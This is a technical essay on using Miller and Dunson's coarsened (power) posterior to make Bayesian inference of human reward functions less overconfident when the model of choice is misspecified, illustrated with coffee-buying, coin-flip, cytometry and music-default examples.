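# Coarsened Bayesian inference as a remedy for overconfident inference of human goals

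## Inferring goals from imperfect choices

Reward inference means estimating a person's goals from their choices. Economists have used a version of it since the 1970s, largely to predict how people would respond to a new tax or policy, as Rawat and Rust (2026) recount in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Machine learning researchers use it to find out what a robot or other automated system should aim for. A reward function represents the person's goals by assigning a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person wants more. Analysts cannot observe these numbers directly, so they infer them from the person's choices, using a model of how people choose.

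Every model of how people choose is somewhat wrong, because people hurry, forget and fall into habits that no short formula captures. Bayesian statistics expresses uncertainty as a probability distribution and updates it as data arrive, but with enough choices, an ordinary Bayesian analysis becomes almost certain of its answer even if the model's errors make that answer wrong. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, proposed a general remedy called the coarsened posterior, which conditions on data generated by the model being close to the observed data rather than identical to them. They applied it to mixture models, time series and regressions, not to human goals.

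### A choice between two options

Imagine a woman who buys either coffee or tea every morning. Write Δ for the reward she gets from coffee minus the reward she gets from tea. If she chose perfectly, one purchase would settle which drink she prefers and later purchases would add nothing. Real people are less consistent. The usual way to allow for that is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability of picking an option $c$ grows exponentially with its reward $r(c)$:

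$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

The sum runs over the available options. The parameter β, the rationality level, sets how reliably the person picks the better one. For two drinks the formula shrinks to

$$P(\text{coffee}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \Delta}}$$

With β = 1 and Δ = 1 she buys coffee on 73% of mornings, and with Δ = 2 on 88%. At β = 0 she is equally likely to choose either drink, regardless of Δ. As β goes to infinity, the probability that she takes the drink she prefers approaches 1.

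The exponential form has two justifications, which explain the randomness differently. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it from a person who settles for a good enough reward. Among all the ways of choosing that fall short of the best reward by a given amount on average, the Boltzmann formula has the highest entropy, so using it adds the fewest assumptions beyond that shortfall. Economists start instead from a person who chooses perfectly, but partly on grounds an onlooker cannot see. If those hidden grounds add a random amount to each option's reward, drawn from an extreme value distribution, her choices look Boltzmann-rational to the onlooker, and β is one divided by the scale of that distribution. Neither derivation allows for a consistent bias towards one option that is unrelated to its reward.

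Bayes' rule turns choices into a distribution over rewards. The analyst begins with a prior, which gives each candidate reward a probability before any data, and multiplies it by the probability of the observed choices under that candidate:

$$P(r \mid c_1,\dots,c_n) \propto P(r)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid r)$$

The result is the posterior. Suppose there are only two candidates, Δ = 1 and Δ = −1, equally probable at the start, with β = 1. Choosing coffee once raises the probability of Δ = 1 to 73%. Each choice of coffee multiplies the odds by *e*, about 2.7, and each choice of tea divides them by *e*, so seven coffees and three teas leave odds of *e*⁴ to 1, a probability of 98%. The same method applies to much more than explicit comparisons. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice among all the paths the person could have taken, and pressing a robot's off switch as a choice not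 to let it continue.

### Sequences of actions

Many actions matter mainly for what they lead to. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from demonstrations, which are sequences of such actions. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) replaced the reward of an option with $Q^*(s,a)$, the total reward a person can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting optimally from then on. The probability of each action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$. If the person's way of acting does not change over time, the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the individual actions, as in the drinks example. They wanted a full distribution over reward functions because behaviour rarely singles out one. In a small example of theirs, three quite different reward functions explain the same behaviour. Bajgar, Abate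 and colleagues (2024) point out in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the framework does not depend on the Boltzmann formula, since using another model of the chooser changes only the likelihood.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exponential to whole paths, so that the probability of a route is proportional to *e* raised to its total reward. In their example, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share a first step. The path model gives each route a probability of one third, while a model that applies the exponential at each step gives 50% to the route that branches off alone and 25% to each of the others. On Pittsburgh taxi trips held out for testing, the path model had an average log probability of −6.85, against −7.91 for the step-by-step model, which makes a typical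 route nearly three times as probable under the path model. So two models can share a reward function and an exponential formula and still predict different behaviour, and an analyst who picks the wrong one will mistake the difference for a fact about what the driver wants.

### When the model is wrong

A model is misspecified when the process behind a person's choices differs from what the model predicts for the true reward, the reward function that describes what the person wants. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an essay on the foundations of the field, argues that this is normal because the link between preferences and behaviour is too complicated for anyone to expect to write it down exactly.

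To say how wrong a model is, statisticians often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, also called relative entropy. If $p$ gives the actual frequencies of the options and $q$ the predicted ones, then

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{c} p(c) \log \frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. If the coffee buyer's true reward difference is Δ = 1 and β = 1, the model predicts that she buys coffee on 73.1% of mornings. But the tea counter is nearer the door, and she actually buys coffee on 65%, so the divergence is about 0.016 nats per choice. The divergence from the actual behaviour to the prediction at the true reward is called the misfit, δ.

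A misfit of 0.016 sounds negligible, and with few data it is. But the log probability of $n$ choices under a candidate reward is a sum of $n$ terms, and for large $n$ it comes close to $n$ times the average term. That average equals minus the KL divergence, plus a quantity that is the same for every candidate. Miller and Dunson use this to show that, roughly,

$$P(r \mid \text{data}) \propto P(r)\, e^{-n D(p \,\|\, q_r)}$$

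where $q_r$ is the prediction under reward $r$. With equal priors, the odds between two candidates are therefore *e* raised to $n$ times the difference between their divergences. Only the difference counts. A candidate at 0.50 nats beats a rival at 0.51 exactly as decisively as a candidate at zero beats a rival at 0.01: about 22,000 to 1 after a thousand choices. Nothing in the calculation registers that the first pair both fit badly.

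With β kept at 1, a Δ of about 0.62 reproduces the coffee buyer's 65%. If the prior over Δ is flat and the observed share of coffees matches her long-run rate, the posterior changes as follows.

| Mornings observed | 95% posterior interval for Δ | Odds of Δ = 0.62 over the true Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.21 to 1.03 | 5 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 to 0.75 | 7 million to 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.58 to 0.66 | over 10⁶⁸ to 1 |

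The interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, just as it would if Δ were 0.62. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) proved a general version of this in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*. Under standard smoothness conditions, the posterior approaches a normal curve whose width falls as 1/√*n*, and it concentrates around the parameter with the smallest KL divergence, even when no parameter gives the actual distribution.

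### The true reward and the best-fitting reward

The posterior converges on the best-fitting reward, the one whose predicted choices are closest to the observed ones in KL divergence. For the coffee buyer this is Δ = 0.62, while her true reward is Δ = 1. Suppose the nearby shop runs out of coffee, and a delivery from farther away would reduce her reward by 0.8. The delivery is worth it at her true Δ of 1, but after a thousand mornings an assistant that relied on the posterior would be almost certain, wrongly, that she should have tea, because 0.62 is less than 0.8.

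Her case also shows that "misspecified" has a narrower meaning in statistics. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, calls a model misspecified when no parameter value yields the actual distribution of the data. The coffee model is not misspecified in this sense, because Δ = 0.62 yields exactly 65%, and no test of fit on her purchases could reveal the problem. Bochkina also remarks that statisticians usually assume the best-fitting parameter is the one they care about, an assumption that is in doubt in reward inference.

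Simulations support this. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards (2022)* describes an experiment with artificial demonstrators whose biases were known. For a very short-sighted demonstrator, a Boltzmann model could match the behaviour almost perfectly, with KL divergence near zero, but the method still failed to recover the true reward because every candidate reward explained the behaviour about equally well. In a more extreme example, Rawat and Rust set the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it, and the model then reproduces the observed behaviour exactly, whatever the person wanted. Such a reward can predict behaviour well until the environment changes, after which its predictions fail.

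### Coverage and prediction

Coverage is how often intervals with a stated probability contain their target quantity. If 95% intervals from many repetitions of a study contain the target 95% of the time, they are calibrated. In reward inference, there are two candidates for the target.

Even when the target is the best-fitting reward, the ordinary posterior can misstate its uncertainty. Kleijn and van der Vaart's example is a normal model that fixes the standard deviation of the data at 1. If the true standard deviation is 2, the model's 95% interval for the mean is half as wide as it should be and covers the mean only about 67% of the time. If it is 0.5, the interval is too wide and almost always covers the mean. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference (2020)* warns that coverage can be arbitrarily far from the stated level. The standard repair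 is the "sandwich" formula, which calculates the spread of the estimate from the data instead of relying on the model.

That repair does not improve coverage of the true reward, Δ = 1. The coffee buyer's intervals already have the right width for Δ = 0.62 and contain that value about 95% of the time. Because they are centered near 0.62, they contain the true value in only a little over half of samples of 100 mornings, and almost never in samples of 1,000, where the intervals are narrower.

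Predictive calibration is a different property, which concerns forecasts of choices. A forecaster is calibrated in this sense if, for example, the woman buys coffee on 65% of the mornings when the forecast is 65%. The misspecified coffee model is perfectly calibrated in this sense. Ziebart and colleagues' method has a related guarantee that a learner matching the relevant averages of the demonstrated behaviour performs as well as the demonstrator, whatever the actual reward weights are. This is useful for imitation, but it also means that good forecasts on held-out choices are weak evidence about the reward.

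### What choices leave open

Even if the Boltzmann formula were exactly right, choices would not fully determine the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2024)* explains that adding the same constant to every option's reward changes no probability, so choices can reveal only differences in reward. They do not reveal the size of those differences either, because β and the reward enter the formula only as a product, and doubling every reward while halving β leaves all the predictions unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2023)* notes that estimating β requires a calibration reward, meaning a case where the analyst already knows what the options are worth. The common Bradley–Terry model of pairwise comparisons sets β to 1.

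The coffee buyer's purchases therefore determine only the product βΔ, which is 0.62. Her true Δ of 1 fits them if β = 0.62. Even more values of Δ fit if she may also have a pull towards one counter. *Attention Limited Reward Learning (2026)* proves that for any candidate rewards, and any β-like multipliers on them, some set of default tendencies fits the observed comparisons exactly. For example, with β = 1, a coffee lover with Δ = 1 and a pull of 0.38 towards tea buys coffee on 65% of mornings. A tea lover with Δ = −1 and a pull of 1.62 towards coffee does the same, so no number of further purchases can distinguish the two.

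Inference becomes overconfident when the analyst fixes these unknowns. The data cannot determine β or the pull, but if the analyst sets them to 1 and zero, the posterior narrows as though those values were known to be correct. One response is to give each unknown its own prior and accept that the posterior will stay wide in those directions. This works for the departures from the Boltzmann formula that the analyst thinks of, but people depart from it in more ways than anyone has listed. The other response is to keep the simple model and trust it less. Can an analyst widen the posterior in this way, without knowing what is wrong with the model, so that a 95% interval contains the true reward about 95% of the time?

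## Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior

The coarsened posterior keeps the model and the prior, and changes only the event the analyst conditions on. Miller and Dunson published a revised version of their 2015 paper in 2019.

### Ideal data and observed data

Miller and Dunson imagine two data sets. The ideal data, $X_1,\dots,X_n$, are unobserved and come from the model at the true parameter. The observed data, $x_1,\dots,x_n$, are a disturbed version of them. For the coffee buyer, the ideal data have coffee on about 73% of mornings, and the observed data, disturbed by the nearby tea counter, have it on 65%. An analyst who doesn't know about the counter can't include it in the model, and assumes only that whatever disturbed the data did not change the frequencies by much.

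This setup targets the true parameter rather than the best-fitting one. In the 2017 talk *Several Interpretations of the Power Posterior*, Miller calls the search for the best-fitting parameter "fitting" and the search for the true one "finding", as when researchers ask whether an exposure causes a disease. Reward inference is mostly a problem of finding.

Methods that look for a bad fit cannot help with the coffee buyer, because the model fits her purchases perfectly with the wrong reward. *The Well-Tempered Likelihood* (Nachman and Thaler, 2026), for example, proposes a correction for particle physics that reduces the effective amount of data when even the best-fitting model fits badly. Miller and Dunson's method can still widen the posterior over her reward, because the analyst can choose in advance how large a disturbance to allow for, although that choice may be wrong.

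### Conditioning on closeness

Let $d_n(X_{1:n}, x_{1:n})$ be some measure of the discrepancy between the two data sets. An analyst who knew that the discrepancy was below some number $r$ could condition on that fact. Usually he does not know a suitable $r$, so Miller and Dunson replace it with a random quantity $R$ that has its own prior, independent of the parameter θ and of the ideal data. The coarsened posterior is

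$$\pi\big(\theta \mid d_n(X_{1:n}, x_{1:n}) < R\big) \;\propto\; \pi(\theta)\, P\big(d_n(X_{1:n}, x_{1:n}) < R \mid \theta\big)$$

Here π(θ) is the prior, and the second factor is the probability that the model at θ generates data within $R$ of the observed data.

The definition gives a direct way to sample from the coarsened posterior by simulation. We draw θ from the prior, use it to generate an artificial data set of size $n$, draw $R$, and keep θ if the artificial data lie within $R$ of the real data. The values of θ kept over many repetitions are a sample from the coarsened posterior. Statisticians already use this procedure, called approximate Bayesian computation, when they cannot calculate a model's likelihood and so have to accept approximate matches. Miller and Dunson want approximate matches even when they can calculate the likelihood. They usually can, which gives them a much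 faster way to compute the coarsened posterior.

The faster route requires measuring discrepancy by KL divergence, though other measures protect against other kinds of disturbance. It also requires giving $R$ an exponential distribution with rate α, the coarsening parameter. $R$ then has mean 1/α and exceeds any value $r$ with probability $e^{-\alpha r}$, so a large α means the analyst expects only a tiny disturbance.

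With these choices the large-sample form takes only a few lines. If the ideal data lie at discrepancy $d$ from the observed data, $R$ exceeds $d$ with probability $e^{-\alpha d}$. Averaging over the ideal data that θ might generate gives

$$P(d_n < R \mid \theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\alpha\, d_n(X_{1:n},\,x_{1:n})} \,\middle|\, \theta\right]$$

As $n$ grows, the frequencies in the ideal data settle on the model's prediction $p_\theta$, and those in the observed data settle on the actual distribution $p_o$. The discrepancy therefore settles on $D(p_o \,\|\, p_\theta)$, and the coarsened posterior approaches

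$$\pi(\theta)\, e^{-\alpha D(p_o \| p_\theta)}$$

up to a constant. The ordinary posterior has the same form with $n$ in place of α, and this one substitution accounts for nearly everything the method does. Where a difference of 0.01 nats gave ordinary odds of about 22,000 to 1 after a thousand observations, the coarsened odds with α = 100 level off at *e* to 1, or about 2.7 to 1.

If the analyst knows the tolerance exactly, so that $R$ always equals some fixed $r$, the limiting posterior keeps candidates with a divergence below $r$ in their prior proportions and gives all others zero probability. An exponential distribution on $R$ instead reduces a candidate's prior weight gradually as its divergence increases.

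Miller and Dunson's theorems allow many other distributions for $R$. They prefer the exponential because it removes a difficult calculation. The divergence splits into two parts:

$$D(p_o \,\|\, p_\theta) = \int p_o \log p_o \;-\; \int p_o \log p_\theta$$

The first part requires an estimate of the whole distribution of the data, which is hard to get when the data are continuous. But the first part is the same for every θ, and the exponential turns the sum into a product, so it becomes a constant factor that cancels when the posterior is normalized.

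### The power posterior

What remains is $e^{\alpha \int p_o \log p_\theta}$. The integral is the long-run average of the log probability of an observation, and the analyst can estimate it by the average over the sample. That gives

$$\exp\Big(\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i)\Big) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(x_i)^{\alpha/n}$$

which is the ordinary likelihood raised to the power α/*n*. This argument requires $n$ to be much larger than α. In the opposite case, with $n$ much smaller than α, the tolerance $R$ is almost zero compared with the random variation in so small a sample. Conditioning on closeness is then almost the same as conditioning on a match, and Miller and Dunson prove that the coarsened posterior approaches the ordinary one, where the power is 1. They connect the two cases with a single formula:

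$$\pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(x_i)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + n}$$

Miller and Dunson call this distribution the power posterior. ζ is close to α/*n* when *n* is large and close to 1 when *n* is small.

The formula for ζ comes from the case where each observation has finitely many possible outcomes, as a choice from a menu does. In a sample of size $n$, the frequencies in the ideal data scatter around the model's prediction roughly like a normal distribution, with variances proportional to 1/*n*. For small discrepancies, the exponential tolerance behaves like a further layer of normal noise, with variances proportional to 1/α. The variances add, so the total is proportional to 1/*n* + 1/α, and a sample with that much scatter has size

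$$\frac{1}{1/n + 1/\alpha} = \frac{\alpha n}{\alpha + n} = n\zeta$$

The power posterior is about as concentrated as an ordinary posterior based on $n\zeta$ observations, so Miller and Dunson read $n\zeta$ as an effective sample size. It is always below both $n$ and α. With α = 100, ten observations count as about 9, a hundred as 50, a thousand as about 91, and a million as just under 100.

A theorem supports the approximation when $n$ is much larger or much smaller than α. In between, the support comes from the argument about variances, which assumes that the observed frequencies are near the predicted ones, and from some examples in which the approximation works well. Miller and Dunson say that its accuracy needs more study.

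Other statisticians had raised likelihoods to fractional powers before, and *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), a review of the field, lists coarsened posteriors as one member of this larger family. According to Miller and Dunson, the earlier work kept the power fixed as the data grew. With a fixed power of one half, the effective sample size is $n/2$, so the posterior still shrinks towards a point as the data grow, but needs twice as much data to reach a given width. Under Miller and Dunson's formula, the power falls towards zero as the data grow, and the posterior keeps a minimum width.

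The power likelihood is not a new model of the data. For a given θ, the values $p_\theta(x)^\zeta$ do not sum to 1, and Miller and Dunson warn against rescaling them until they do. Rescaling would produce another model with one more parameter, and it would not be expected to give the same protection. (For the Boltzmann-rational model, it would amount to lowering β.)

The method takes one extra line of code, which multiplies the log-likelihood by ζ. Algorithms that sample from the ordinary posterior usually still work, and often run faster, because a flatter distribution is easier to explore. If the ordinary posterior has an exact solution, the coarsened posterior usually does too.

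Miller and Dunson also prove that a slight change in the distribution of the data changes the limiting coarsened posterior only slightly, provided that the distribution's divergence from each candidate's prediction also changes only slightly. The ordinary posterior lacks this robustness in large samples. However, the theorem does not guarantee anything about coverage.

### A coin that is almost fair

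In Miller and Dunson's simplest example, a team repeats an experiment with two possible outcomes, such as flipping a coin, to find out whether the coin is fair. The only unknown is the probability of heads. The team gives a probability of one half to the coin being exactly fair and, if it is not, considers every probability of heads between 0 and 1 equally likely. The coin is fair, but a problem with the experiment, such as a change of conditions or a recording error, makes the recorded outcome heads 51% of the time.

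To choose α, the team has to express a tolerance in nats. Near a fair coin, the KL divergence is about twice the square of the shift in the share of heads. If they want to allow for shifts of about 0.02, the expected tolerance should be 2 × 0.02² = 0.0008 nats. The expected tolerance equals 1/α, so α is 1,250.

Both posteriors have a closed form. If $\bar{x}$ is the share of heads and $B$ is the beta function, then

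$$P(\text{fair} \mid \text{data}) = \frac{1}{1 + 2^m\, B\big(1 + m\bar{x},\; 1 + m(1-\bar{x})\big)}$$

with $m = n$ for the ordinary posterior and $m = n\zeta$ for the power posterior. The table applies this formula to a coin that shows exactly 51% heads and to another that shows exactly 56%. It gives the probability that each coin is fair.

| Flips | Ordinary, 51% heads | Coarsened, 51% heads | Ordinary, 56% heads | Coarsened, 56% heads |
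|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89% | 88% | 80% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 94% | 2% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 96% | almost 0 | 0.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.00005% | 96% | almost 0 | 0.4% |

With 51% heads, the two posteriors agree at first. A thousand flips are too few to distinguish 51% from 50%, and both posteriors favor the fair coin because the alternative spreads its probability over every possible bias, including many that the data rule out. The ordinary posterior probability that the coin is fair drops below one half at about 24,000 flips, and by 100,000 the team would be almost certain, wrongly, that the coin is unfair. The coarsened probability settles at 96%.

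With 56% heads, the coarsened posterior also rejects the fair coin, but more slowly. The contrast arises because the tolerance $R$ is exponentially distributed. A shift of 0.01 corresponds to a divergence of 0.0002 nats, which $R$ exceeds with probability 78%. A shift of 0.06 corresponds to 0.0072 nats, nine times the expected tolerance, which $R$ exceeds about once in 8,000 draws. So the method can still distinguish large departures from small ones, provided that α is set to match the size of departure that should count as small.

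Miller and Dunson also used this example to check the power approximation, because the exact coarsened posterior is easy to compute. Averaged over 1,000 simulated data sets, the exact and approximate curves were indistinguishable on a plot.

The 96% depends heavily on the prior, however. Miller and Dunson gave the exactly fair coin a prior probability of one half, and coarsening kept a small disturbance from ruling it out. With a flat prior over all values instead, after an unlimited number of flips with 51% heads, the coarsened 95% interval for the probability of heads runs from 0.482 to 0.538. It contains 0.5, but its center is still 0.51. For the coin with 56% heads, the interval runs from 0.532 to 0.587, which excludes 0.5. A prior over rewards is often smooth in this way, since analysts seldom have a reason to single out one exact value. With a smooth prior, coarsening widens the interval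 but does not move it towards the truth.

### Clusters of cells and the order of a time series

Miller and Dunson tested their method on real data from flow cytometry, a technique that measures several properties of each cell in a sample. Cells of one type tend to form a cluster, and experts traditionally find the clusters by drawing boundaries by hand. The data came from 12 blood samples from patients who had received blood or marrow transplants, with four measurements per cell. Miller and Dunson modeled the data as a mixture of up to 20 normal distributions. Real clusters are not normally distributed, so the ordinary posterior covers each one with several components. In one sample of 23,377 cells, where the expert had found three clusters, the ordinary posterior typically produced 13 components that each held more than 2% of the cells.

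To choose α, Miller and Dunson clustered samples 1 to 6 using a range of values and compared the results with the expert's clusters. They scored agreement with the F-measure, which matches each of the expert's clusters with the most similar cluster found by the algorithm and averages the overlaps, weighted by cluster size. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. The average score was highest at α = 200, and they then used that value on samples 7 to 12. In the sample of 23,377 cells, this gives the data the weight of about 198 cells.

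In *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, Li, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) later ran other methods on the same samples, including the elbow method. This is an old rule of thumb that stops adding clusters when another cluster no longer makes the existing ones much tighter.

| Sample | Ordinary posterior | Coarsened, α = 200 | Elbow method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
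| 8 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 11 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 12 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Coarsening raised the average score from 0.53, under the ordinary posterior, to 0.91. The elbow method averaged 0.95, doing about as well as coarsening on five samples and much better on sample 7. The test is therefore good evidence that coarsening repairs a badly overconfident Bayesian analysis, but weaker evidence that people need coarsening to count clusters.

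Sample 7's score also depended heavily on α, rising from 0.67 to 0.94 when Miller and Dunson raised α to 500. Li and colleagues point out that the best value of α varied widely even among the six training samples. All 12 samples came from the same study and the same measuring technique. If they need different amounts of coarsening, an α that suits one person's choices may not suit another's. The training step also relied on an expert's labels. In reward inference, the corresponding labels would be people's actual goals, which the analyst is trying to infer.

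For the cytometry test, Miller and Dunson used a faster procedure instead of sampling from the power posterior, which is awkward for mixture models. The procedure assigns cells to clusters in the ordinary way and applies the power ζ only when it updates the clusters' sizes and shapes. On simulated one-dimensional data, it gave similar results to a slower algorithm that does target the power posterior.

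Coarsening can still find too many clusters. Li and colleagues simulated two clusters with skewed shapes. Coarsening found two clusters when both were equally skewed, but when one was much more skewed than the other, it split that one into several. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) state their conclusion in their title, *Power Posteriors Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components in a Finite Mixture*. Statisticians still use the method. In *Robust discovery of mutational signatures using power posteriors*, Xue, Miller and colleagues (2026) apply it to patterns of mutations in tumours and report that it recovers more of the true patterns than the leading alternatives.

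Miller and Dunson's other main test used simulated data from an autoregressive model of order 4, in which each value in a series depends on the previous four values plus random noise. They added a small regular wave that the model does not include. As the series grew towards 10,000 values, the ordinary posterior moved to orders well above 4, because extra terms helped the model fit the wave. With α = 250, the coarsened posterior settled on a distribution that favoured order 4.

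A Bayesian comparison of models penalizes each extra parameter by about half the logarithm of the sample size, while the gain from a better fit grows in proportion to the sample size. Suppose an extra parameter improves the fit by 0.002 nats per value. With 10,000 values, the gain is 20 nats and the penalty is about 5, so the ordinary posterior strongly favors including the parameter. With α = 250, the effective sample size is 244, so the gain is about 0.5 nats and the penalty is about 3, and the coarsened posterior favors the simpler model. More data cannot reverse this, because the effective sample size never exceeds 250.

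In both tests, the truth was simpler than the best-fitting model, and coarsening helped by keeping the posterior from favoring needlessly complex models. It might help in a similar way in reward inference if an analyst allows for many possible goals and the ordinary posterior includes extra ones to explain someone's habits. The coffee buyer's problem is different because her true reward and her best-fitting reward are two values of the same number, so neither is simpler than the other.

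### From data to choices

A model of choice predicts what a person will do in a situation, but not which situations the person will meet. It is therefore a conditional model, written $p(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the situation and $y$ the response. Regression has the same form, and Miller and Dunson extend their method to it by assuming that $x$ is observed exactly and only $y$ has been disturbed. They did not apply this extension to human goals, and no published work seems to, so the formulas and numbers for choices that follow are a new application of their result.

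Write $s$ for the situation, including the options on offer, $c$ for the choice and $r$ for the reward function. The divergence becomes an average over situations:

$$D_r = \sum_s p(s) \sum_c p(c \mid s)\, \log\frac{p(c \mid s)}{P(c \mid s, r)}$$

Here $p(s)$ is how often each situation arises, $p(c \mid s)$ is how often the person actually makes each choice in it, and $P(c \mid s, r)$ is the model's prediction. At the true reward, $D_r$ is the misfit δ. The rest of the derivation goes through as before, and the power posterior is

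$$P(r \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(r)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid s_i, r)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + n}$$

For the Boltzmann-rational model, each factor is the formula from the first example, calculated over the options available at the time. After 1,000 mornings, the ordinary odds in favour of the coffee buyer's best-fitting reward over her true one are 7 million to 1. With α = 100, they are about 4 to 1, and they never rise above 5 to 1 however many mornings are observed.

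Because $D_r$ is an average, it can be small even when the model is badly wrong in a few situations. Suppose the model is exactly right in 99% of situations and off by 0.5 nats in the remaining 1%. The average misfit is only 0.005 nats, which is what an analyst with α = 200 expects. If those rare situations, such as emergencies, are the ones that reveal what the person cares about most, the method would make too little allowance for the error in them.

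Demonstrations raise another difficulty because each action depends on earlier ones. Miller and Dunson have a version for time series in which each factor is the probability of the next value given the earlier ones, again raised to the power ζ. It assumes that the process behind the data keeps the same statistical pattern over time, which would not hold for a person who is still learning. The analyst must also decide what counts as one observation. Suppose there are 100 recorded drives of 20 steps each, and α = 100. If each drive is one observation, ζ is 0.5. If each step is one observation, *n* is 2,000 and ζ is about 0.048. This choice changes the data's total weight in the posterior by a factor of about ten, so a value of α can be interpreted only if the analyst states what counts as one observation.

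### What coarsening leaves undone

Miller and Dunson acknowledge that their method hardly changes the bias of an estimate, which is its most important limitation for inferring human goals. For a model of given complexity, they write, the coarsened posterior has much the same center as the ordinary one but is less concentrated around it, provided the prior is not too strong. The data in a coarsened analysis never count for more than α observations, so the prior always keeps some influence, whereas in an ordinary analysis the data eventually overwhelm any reasonable prior. A prior worth 100 coin flips retains about 7% of the weight when α is 1,250, and half of it when α is 100. Whether this improves the estimate depends on how good the prior was.

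Too much coarsening, from an α too small for the actual disturbance, makes intervals wider than necessary and tends to select models that are too simple. If the coin experiment had no disturbance, an analyst using α = 1,250 would report an interval about nine times as wide as necessary after 100,000 flips. Miller and Dunson expect some coarsening to help in most applications, since models are almost always wrong, but the amount has to match the size of the error.

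In ordinary Bayesian inference, an analyst can use the posterior from half the data as the prior for the other half and get the same answer as from a single analysis. This generally does not work with a coarsened posterior. With α = 1,250, a batch of 1,000 flips counts as 556, so two batches analyzed in turn count as 1,111, while all 2,000 flips analyzed together count as 769. If the analyst updates after every flip, each flip has a power of 1,250/1,251. After 100,000 flips, they would count as 99,920 instead of 1,235, and almost all the protection would be lost. For the power posterior, the analyst can easily avoid this by storing each candidate's total log-likelihood and multiplying it by the current ζ whenever an answer is needed. Miller and Dunson do not regard the failure of the usual updating rule as incoherent. They point to Jeffrey conditionalization, a more general rule for revising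 beliefs that covers cases where someone receives only partial information.

A single α coarsens every part of the model equally, even though some parts may be more wrong than others. Jewson notes that one power cannot, in general, give every parameter the right amount of uncertainty, even when the target is the best-fitting parameter. Miller and Dunson suggest using different amounts of coarsening for different parts of the likelihood but leave the idea to future work. Huber, Marcellino and Scheckel applied it to economic forecasting in *Coarsened Bayesian VARs* (2023), where each variable can have its own degree of misspecification. A model of human choice might likewise need more coarsening for hurried decisions than for careful ones.

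Miller and Dunson offer no guarantee about coverage when there is a disturbance, and leave this to future work. The coin example with a flat prior shows why such a guarantee is hard to give. After very many flips, the coarsened 95% interval settles at the disturbed share of heads, plus or minus about 0.028. Under one steady disturbance, the interval therefore contains the true value in nearly every repetition of the experiment if the disturbance shifts the share by less than 0.028, and in almost none if the shift is larger. Coverage of 95% could arise only across many coins or many people whose disturbances differ in size, and only if α matched the spread of those sizes.

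## A small steady bias in two-option choices

Two-option choices are an easy case for coarsening because the analyst has only one number to infer, and a steady bias shifts the evidence about that number by a fixed amount.

Suppose a listener prefers jazz to pop, with a reward difference Δ of 1 and β = 1. If she chooses jazz with probability $p$, her log-odds of choosing it are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which equal βΔ in the Boltzmann-rational model. With no default, her log-odds would be 1, and she would choose jazz 73% of the time. But her music app plays pop after every song unless she switches to jazz, and she tends to leave the default alone. This lowers her log-odds to 0.5, so she chooses jazz 62% of the time. An analyst who sets β to 1 and doesn't know about the default will infer a reward difference of 0.5 instead of 1.

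### A weak default and a strong one

With a flat prior and plenty of data, the posterior over Δ is close to a normal curve centered on the observed log-odds. Its standard deviation is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m\,p(1-p)}}$$

where $p$ is the share of jazz and $m$ is the effective number of choices. In an ordinary analysis $m$ is simply $n$. If the analyst records 10,000 choices and the share matches her long-run rate, the posterior is 0.50 ± 0.02. The true value of 1 lies 24 standard deviations away.

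The misfit is

$$\delta = 0.622 \log\frac{0.622}{0.731} + 0.378 \log\frac{0.378}{0.269} \approx 0.028 \text{ nats}$$

Suppose the analyst knows δ, though in practice he would have to estimate or guess it, and sets α to 1/δ, about 36. The expected tolerance then equals the actual misfit. The 10,000 choices count as just under 36, and the posterior widens to 0.50 ± 0.35. The 95% interval, from −0.18 to 1.18, now contains the true value. It also contains negative values, and there is about a 7% posterior probability that she prefers pop.

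Coarsening therefore makes the analysis slightly worse at determining which genre she prefers. The ordinary posterior was certain that she prefers jazz, and it was right because the default was too weak to reverse her choices. Coarsening helps with questions about how much she prefers jazz. Suppose a jazz concert ticket costs more than a pop concert ticket, and the difference is equivalent to 0.8 units of reward. At her true Δ of 1, the jazz ticket is worth the extra cost. The ordinary posterior assigns almost no probability to Δ exceeding 0.8, while the coarsened posterior assigns 19%. Both peak at 0.5, so an assistant that acted on its best guess would buy the pop ticket either way. The wider posterior is useful only if the assistant can respond to its uncertainty, such as by asking her.

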